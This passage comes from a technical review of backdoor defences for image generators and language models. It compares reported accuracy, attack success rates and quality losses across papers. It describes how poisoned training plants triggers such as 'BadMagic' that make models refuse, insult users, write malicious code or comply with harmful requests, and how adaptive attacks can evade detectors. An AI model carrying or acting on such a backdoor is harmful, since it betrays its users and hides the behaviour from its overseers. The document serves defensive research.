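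Li and colleagues tested NaviT2I and their own detector, NDDL, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α, which are also transformers. They used the Rickrolling attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and presumably on PixArt-α. The table compares accuracy on the same kind of attack within each group's tests.

| Test | Image generator | NaviT2I | The group's own detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, BadT2I | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 81.3% | 93.0% |
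| | SDXL | 85.1% | 89.9% |
| | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 51.2% | 81.1% |
| Li and colleagues, Rickrolling | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 88.0% | 98.2% |
| | SDXL | 84.1% | 97.3% |
| | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 83.8% | 91.2% |
| Li and colleagues, probably Rickrolling | PixArt-α | 85.5% | 92.3% |

Both groups' own detectors became less accurate on transformers, but the groups' results for NaviT2I differ. It failed completely in one test and lost only about 4 points in the other. The attacks may explain the difference. Rickrolling changes the text encoder, so the denoiser receives an unusual text embedding from the first step, which is the step NaviT2I examines. BadT2I changes the denoiser itself, so its effect on the first step's activations could depend more on the denoiser's design.

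The groups also disagree about SDXL, where architecture cannot be the reason. For EvilEdit on that model, Wang and colleagues measured NaviT2I's accuracy at 49.7%, while Li and colleagues measured it at 96.2%. Li and colleagues may have used benign prompts on different subjects from the triggered ones, which would make detection easier. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in Wang and colleagues' EvilEdit test, too, every triggered prompt contained a dog and no benign prompt did. Failed triggers are another possible cause. Until someone runs both sets of prompts on the same backdoored model, NaviT2I's accuracy on newer models remains uncertain.

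TNC-Detect needed substantial changes to run on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The detector normally compares a model's noise predictions at neighbouring steps, but Stable Diffusion 3 Medium predicts a velocity, the direction and rate at which the image should change. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the latent images themselves. They also lowered the thresholds from 2.5–6 standard deviations above the benign average to 1.5–2.

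The lower thresholds could cause many false alarms, because the detector checks many steps. If benign values follow a bell curve, a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations flags 6.7% of benign prompts at a single step. An accuracy of 81.1% means the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks add up to about 38 percentage points, but the published figures don't separate the two.

NaviT2I might also have done better if adapted to the new architecture. Changing only the threshold would not have been enough, because its AUROC was also about 0.5.

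The loss of accuracy matters for ordinary users even when the detector still appears to perform well. NDDL misclassified 1.8% of prompts on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 8.8% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its false positive rate could therefore be as high as 17.6% on the newer model, compared with at most 3.6% on the older one.

NDDL was also worse at finding the trigger within a prompt on newer models. For the Rickrolling attack, it identified the complete trigger in 96.0% of cases on Stable Diffusion v1.5, 94.5% on SDXL and 87.5% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. NaviT2I's rate fell from 93.3% on v1.5 to 75.5% on 3.5. A defence that rewrites only the suspicious words would therefore more often leave part of the trigger in place or alter unrelated words.

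### Black-box defences, repairs and rewriting on newer models

The evidence that black-box defences work on newer generators is weak. In Li and colleagues' tests, UFID scored 42.2% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 52.5% on PixArt-α, so it was useless on both. BlackMirror's developers tested it only on Stable Diffusion v1.5. It might transfer to newer models better than UFID, because it only compares prompts with pictures and doesn't depend on the generator's design. A newer model that follows prompts more closely would also produce fewer accidental mismatches for BlackMirror to check.

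There is even less evidence about repair. Wang and colleagues extended their detector to newer models but tested their repair method, TNC-Detox, on Stable Diffusion v1.4. TNC-Detox's training losses compare noise predictions, so the method would need changes for a model that predicts velocity. Editing tools such as UCE may need changes too, because they alter cross-attention layers, whereas Stable Diffusion 3.5 processes text and image together in joint attention layers.

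Prompt rewriting would need no technical changes to work with newer generators, since it only alters the text, but its effect on quality could differ. If a newer generator follows descriptions more literally, rewriting "beautiful car" as "stunning metallic chariot" is more likely to produce an actual chariot. A generator that understands paraphrases better might still produce a car.

### Newer attacks

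A detector can also fail because the attack is new. Li and colleagues tested five detectors on several attacks, including STEBA, which Pan, Chen and colleagues published in 2026. All five did worse on STEBA than on any other attack, on both Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL. NaviT2I's accuracy on v1.5 was 96.3% for BadT2I but 79.8% for STEBA, and its accuracy for STEBA on SDXL was 70.8%.

Even STEDF, a detector published in the same paper as the STEBA attack, scored 89.3% on it, compared with 96.2–99.3% on the other four attacks on v1.5. NDDL scored 96.8%, which supports its developers' argument that learning how benign generation behaves is more general than looking for a particular anomaly.

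STEBA already existed when Li and colleagues evaluated NDDL. They trained the detector only on benign prompts, but they could still have chosen its design and settings after seeing how it performed on known attacks. A stricter test would use attacks published after the detector was finished. STEBA provided such a test for NaviT2I, published in 2025, which did much worse on it than on older attacks.

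### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how a detector works can try to design a backdoor that avoids it. When Wang and colleagues tested such an attack against TNC-Detect, detection became less accurate, but the attacked model's pictures also became much worse, with and without the trigger.

This loss of quality would help defenders, because a user who checks a model's quality before adopting it might reject it. But the test covered only one detector, so it doesn't show that evading other detectors would reduce quality as much. Developers who report only results on existing attacks leave this question open.

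### From laboratory tests to real services

Researchers made the backdoors in these trials. Wang and colleagues downloaded three backdoored models released by the attacks' developers and made the other two by following published methods. Sharing models and methods makes the experiments easier to repeat, but it also means different groups often test the same few backdoors. If a detector happens to suit a particular released model, several papers could report the same misleading success.

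Testing many prompts on one backdoor does not show how well a detector works on others. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts per attack, enough to measure accuracy on one backdoored model fairly precisely. But each of their five backdoors had a single trigger and a single target, and a different trigger could give a very different result, as changing the targets did for UFID. With the same computing time, testing 20 backdoors with 50 prompts each would probably reveal more about how well a detector generalises than testing one backdoor with 1,000 prompts.

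The prompts are also only partly realistic. Wang and colleagues used MS-COCO captions, which were written to describe photographs rather than to request pictures. Li and colleagues had a language model write the prompts for their BlackMirror test in the style of photo captions. The DiffusionDB prompts in the NDDL test are closer to ordinary use.

Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on their own server, and the outside auditor in their paper is hypothetical. A trial with a real provider could show whether the arrangement is workable.

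BlackMirror's developers likewise recommend it for online services but tested it on a model they ran themselves. A live service may process requests in ways that affect the detector. For example, if the service automatically adds details to short prompts, BlackMirror could block a harmless request because the picture contains objects the user never mentioned. The provider could avoid this by comparing the picture with the expanded prompt, but an outside user would not normally see that prompt.

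Laboratory trials also can't measure how common backdoored models are on public hubs, which affects whether a defence is worth the loss of output quality. A provider might accept some loss to make an unfamiliar download safer, but the same loss would be harder to justify for a model from a trusted developer, which is presumably much less likely to have a backdoor. Scanning a large sample of public models could help to estimate how common backdoors are, but only if people checked the flagged models by hand. If backdoored models are rare, most flags would be false alarms, as with rare attacks on a service.

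## Trials on language models

Defences for language models show the same conflict between robustness and output quality. Methods that repair the weights often either lower the quality of ordinary answers or leave many attacks working. In one trial, paraphrasing the prompts lowered quality and also left many attacks working. The main exception is CleanGen, which intervenes while the model generates text. It barely affects harmless answers if the defender has a suitable second model for comparison.

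### Text backdoors and measures of answer quality

A language model writes one token at a time, at each step assigning a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by training the model on examples that pair a trigger with the response they want. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, used triggers such as the made-up word "BadMagic" and the phrase "Current year: 2024". A triggered model may refuse a harmless request, insult the user or insert malicious code into a program. In a jailbreaking attack, it helps with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

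For jailbreaking, the attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of triggered harmful requests that the model does not refuse. In the BackdoorLLM tests, the clean version of Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 21% of harmful requests without a trigger and 26% with one, so even a repair that fully removed the backdoor would not bring the ASR to zero.

Researchers score benign answers in several ways. Task accuracy is the share of questions with a checkable answer that the model gets right. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts a sample of text with T tokens:

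PPL = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. Damage usually raises a model's perplexity, but a model with low perplexity may still answer questions incorrectly.

MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions, with each answer scored out of 10 by a stronger model such as GPT-4o. Of these measures, it is the closest to what users care about. However, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) warn in *BEEAR* that it mainly reflects style and may miss a loss of reasoning ability.

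### Two early repairs

CROW, by Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, is a weight repair that needs about 100 clean examples but no clean model and no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the observation that a clean model's internal state changes smoothly from one layer to the next, while a trigger causes abrupt jumps. If Hₜ⁽ˡ⁾ is the state for token t at layer l, the consistency loss is the average over all tokens and layers of:

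1 − cos(Hₜ⁽ˡ⁾, Hₜ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

The defender has no trigger to train on, so CROW makes a substitute. It shifts the numbers that represent the input by a small amount ε, in the direction that increases this loss. It then fine-tunes the model to keep its states smooth despite the shift:

L = L_LM + α · L_cons

L_LM is the next-token prediction loss on clean text, L_cons is the consistency loss on the shifted input, and α sets the balance between them. The repair takes less than four minutes on one A100 GPU.

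The table gives averages over five attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Plain fine-tuning used the same 100 examples.

| Backdoor target | Defence | ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | None | 33.2% | 2.51 |
| | Fine-tuning | 10.2% | 5.27 |
| | CROW | 0.5% | 3.77 |
| Refusing the request | None | 84.1% | 4.39 |
| | Fine-tuning | 66.4% | 4.61 |
| | CROW | 4.7% | 4.19 |

Min and colleagues conclude that CROW preserves helpfulness, since its scores are close to or above those of the undefended models. But the undefended models in the insult test averaged only 2.51, which left plenty of room for improvement, and fine-tuning raised their scores twice as much as CROW did. CROW's consistency loss therefore seems to lower helpfulness by about 1.5 points, unless other differences in training explain the gap.

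On a code-writing model, increasing α from 5.5 to 11 cut the ASR from 0.87% to zero but lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23. Min and colleagues used an α of 11 for the refusal attacks.

BEEAR, by Zeng and colleagues, also needs the weights, along with examples of safe and unsafe answers. It alternates between two steps. In the first, it searches for a single disturbance δ that makes the model begin its answers to harmful requests with "Sure" instead of refusing. It adds δ to the model's internal state at the ninth of 32 layers, for the last five tokens of the prompt. In the second, it trains the model to refuse even when δ is present, and also trains it on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. The method assumes that different triggers push the internal state in roughly the same direction, so δ can stand in for a trigger the defender has never seen.

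BEEAR reduced the attack success rate to below 10% across eight backdoored models, and MT-Bench scores rose by 0.01 to 1.14 points. These gains are weak evidence that the repair is harmless. Zeng and colleagues stopped each repair when the MT-Bench score stabilised, so they used the same measure to guide the repair and to report its effect. They also acknowledge that the attacks had damaged the models. The original version of one model could reach 6.37, but the backdoored version scored 3.62 before the repair and only 4.23 after it.

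### Retests in 2026

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested both repairs on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with three jailbreaking backdoors. The triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. Each cell gives the ASR followed by the MT-Bench score.

| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
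|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% / 5.30 | 92.9% / 5.21 | 77.8% / 5.04 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% / 5.40 | 87.9% / 5.44 | 24.2% / 5.32 |
| CROW | 75.8% / 5.16 | 90.9% / 5.31 | 76.8% / 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% / 1.59 | 58.6% / 4.74 | 16.2% / 4.56 |
| Dummy backdoor (own method) | 1.0% / 5.44 | 7.1% / 5.42 | 2.0% / 5.19 |

CROW kept the answers useful but hardly affected the attacks. BEEAR stopped more attacks but lost the most quality of any method tested. With its score of 1.59 against the random string, the model would be almost useless. The repaired model may have refused nearly everything, which would lower both the ASR and the helpfulness score.

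Iwahana and colleagues' own method also needs the weights. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same goal as the attacker's, then trains the model to refuse when the known trigger appears. This can also remove the unknown backdoor because the two backdoors change the model in similar ways. The researchers measured the difference in the model's internal state with and without each trigger. In the middle and later layers, these differences had a cosine similarity of 0.8–1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6–0.8 for triggers of different types.

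This is the best result among the weight repairs, but repairing an already trained Mistral-7B lowered its MT-Bench score by 0.4 to 0.6 points, from about 4.6. The defender must also guess the attacker's goal. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests.

CROW's effect on quality looks worse when researchers measure knowledge instead of judged helpfulness. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat that biased its answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Most of the backdoored models scored within 5 percentage points of the clean model's 46% on MMLU, but their scores fell substantially after CROW. Das and colleagues suggest that the training that planted the backdoor also changed weights the model needs for ordinary questions, so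 reversing those changes harms its answers to them.

How well a defence works also depends on how the attacker poisoned the data. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) reports that CROW and BEEAR cut the attack success rate (ASR) to between 5% and 20% when the attacker had given the poisoned examples wrong answers. The ASR was still between 62% and 94% for "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to examples whose correct answer is already the target.

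### Replacing suspicious tokens during generation

*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the weights unchanged and compares the suspect model with a reference model. The reference model may also be backdoored, but not by the same attacker. The defender needs both models' token probabilities and control over which token comes next, so someone who sees only finished answers can't use this method.

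The suspect model first proposes four tokens. The reference model then calculates how likely it would have been to write each of them, and CleanGen computes a suspicion score:

s = P(token) / P_ref(token)

If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen discards that token and any proposed after it. The reference model generates a replacement, and the suspect model continues from there. Suppose a triggered model is about to call the user "stupid", giving that word a probability of 0.9, while the reference model gives it 0.001. The score is 0.9/0.001 = 900, so CleanGen replaces the word.

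In the original tests, CleanGen lowered the attack success rates of five backdoors from 20–77% to 0–3%. MT-Bench scores changed by −0.04 to +0.12 points with CleanGen, while pruning lowered them by 1.9 to 3.9 points. CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens in benign answers, and generation took about 1.3 times as long.

Two retests of CleanGen in 2026 also found little loss in output quality. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that CleanGen reduced the ASR of three attacks from 90% or more to zero, while the benign score barely changed for two of them and improved slightly for the third. Das and colleagues found that CleanGen barely affected MMLU scores, whereas CROW clearly lowered them, but they note that CleanGen requires keeping two models in memory.

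Both retests used a clean reference model that suited the task. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), the reference had been trained on a different task, and CleanGen reduced benign performance much more, from 74.4 to 65.2, 84.6 to 59.4 and 84.8 to 56.8 on three classification tasks. CleanGen still blocked a fixed target phrase completely, but the ASR remained about 70% when the backdoor swapped one valid label for another.

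The threshold helps to explain both problems. A probability can't exceed 1, so a token can reach a score of 20 only if the reference gives it a probability of 0.05 or less. A wrong label will pass if the reference gives it a probability above 0.05. A correct answer may be flagged if only the suspect model has learned it. For example, a furniture company's model might give the name of one of its sofas a probability of 0.9. If the reference wasn't trained on the name and gives it 0.01, the score is 90 and CleanGen replaces a correct word.

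In the tests by Das and colleagues, CleanGen's reference model was the clean model from which they had made the backdoored ones, so a defender could have used the clean model instead, as in the TNC-Detox trial. CleanGen is more useful when the suspect model has abilities that the reference lacks, but it is then also more likely to replace good tokens.

### BackdoorLLM's common test

BackdoorLLM allows a more direct comparison because Li and colleagues tested six defences on the same backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using perplexity to measure quality. Each cell gives the average ASR over five attacks, followed by the perplexity.

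| Defence | Refusing harmless requests | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% / 7.66 | 96.1% / 7.42 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% / 7.66 | 83.8% / 7.42 |
| Storing weights with 4-bit precision | 81.5% / 7.56 | 83.0% / 7.42 |
| Pruning | 27.2% / 11.93 | 85.7% / 11.32 |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 18.1% / 7.66 | 83.6% / 7.42 |
| CleanGen | 0.09% / 7.66 | 42.2% / 7.42 |
| CROW | 4.7% / 7.66 | 85.6% / 7.44 |

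Measured by perplexity, only pruning clearly reduced quality. But perplexity doesn't seem to reflect damage from methods that act during generation. For the refusal backdoors, the researchers set the sampling temperature to 3, which makes unlikely tokens much more likely. A token that was 1,000 times as probable as another becomes only 10 times as probable, so the model would probably write nonsense. Yet the perplexity was identical to the undefended model's for all five attacks. The researchers probably calculated it from the unchanged weights on a fixed text. If so, CleanGen's perfect result is also weak evidence about the quality of its answers.

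CleanGen's ASR of 0.09% is also doubtful. The benchmark used 200 test prompts for refusal, so a single success would give 0.5%. The five results behind the average range from 0.03 to 0.13 and look like fractions printed as percentages, which would make the true average about 9%. Min and colleagues got a much higher average, 46.5%, on what appear to be the same backdoored models, since the undefended ASRs match to two decimal places. CROW may therefore be better than CleanGen at removing refusal backdoors, contrary to the table.

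The jailbreaking results also need correcting. The undefended scores in this comparison match those for sentiment classification in the benchmark's table of attacks. The jailbreaking scores in that table average 84.2%. Against that baseline, CleanGen halved the ASR and the other five defences barely changed it. Iwahana and colleagues also found that CROW barely reduces jailbreaking. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and that jailbreaking is harder to suppress because it has no fixed target phrase.

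### Changing or checking the prompt

A black-box defender, such as someone using an ordinary chat service, can't use most of these methods but can still edit the prompt. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes one such method, ONION, which uses a separate language model to find words that don't fit. ONION calculates the perplexity of the whole prompt, then recalculates it with each word removed in turn. It deletes any word whose removal makes the text much more predictable. In "Summarise BadMagic this article", it would probably delete "BadMagic".

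ONION works mainly against odd words inserted into a sentence. A trigger based on Shakespearean style has no single word to delete, and the trigger "Current year: 2024" reads quite naturally. ONION could also delete a rare word that the user needs, such as the name of a drug.

Paraphrasing performed poorly in the published test, although it changes the whole prompt and might remove a wider range of triggers. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested it against an emoji trigger on a model that fills in hidden tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. After paraphrasing, 94.92% of attacks still worked, only slightly fewer than before. The share of harmless questions that received a valid answer fell from 82.81% to 66.41%, and the average answer score fell from 4.32 to 3.96.

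Paraphrasing therefore reduced the model's valid answers by about a fifth and barely improved security. This looks like a much larger loss than CleanGen's, although the models and measures differ. The security gain may have been small because the paraphrasing tool kept the emoji. The result comes from an unusual kind of language model, so paraphrasing might do better or worse on an ordinary one.

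Another defence uses the paraphrase only as a check. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a version that translates the prompt into German and back, then compares the model's responses to the two prompts. A large difference suggests that the translation removed a trigger. As with the image detectors, benign users face false alarms and extra computation rather than worse answers. The check should work better for factual questions than for creative requests, because two good poems on the same subject can differ greatly.

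### Whether text tolerates rewriting better than images

Paraphrasing should in principle harm a question less than an image prompt. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" have the same answer, while small changes to an image prompt can alter the lighting, layout or objects. But this is an inference, and the fall in valid answers in the masked diffusion test is evidence against it. That fall can't be fairly compared with the rise in Fréchet inception distance when PEPPER rewrites image prompts, because the two metrics measure different things.

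Exact wording matters more for some text than for any picture. If a user asks for a quotation to be proofread, a paraphrase removes the wording they want checked. In a programming request, changing a variable name or an error message could make the answer useless. These examples are also inferences, but research on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, provides related evidence. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports that a simple defence, which keeps only the part of a request describing what the circuit must do, lowers the quality of the code because the discarded wording often contains useful design guidance. The paper proposes calculating the next token's scores from both the full and the shortened request, then combining them according to how much they differ. This requires access to the model's token scores, so it would not help a user who sees only text.

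Some triggers also survive any faithful paraphrase. Some of the backdoors that Das and colleagues tested responded to a topic rather than a particular word. For example, a rewriter can't remove Joe Biden from a question about him without changing its meaning.

A defender could rewrite the training data instead. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) reports that rewriting methods caused no significant loss across seven language benchmarks, and that one method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B by 8.1 points. The rewriting apparently happens before fine-tuning, so users' prompts would reach the model unchanged. However, rewriting requires control over the training data and can't help someone who has downloaded a model that already has a backdoor.

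A rewriter could paraphrase a prompt but leave its code and quotations unchanged. This would probably preserve more of what users need, but an attacker could put the trigger in the unchanged text. In the code attack that Min and colleagues tested, the trigger "BadMagic" appeared in the description inside the function that the model had to complete.
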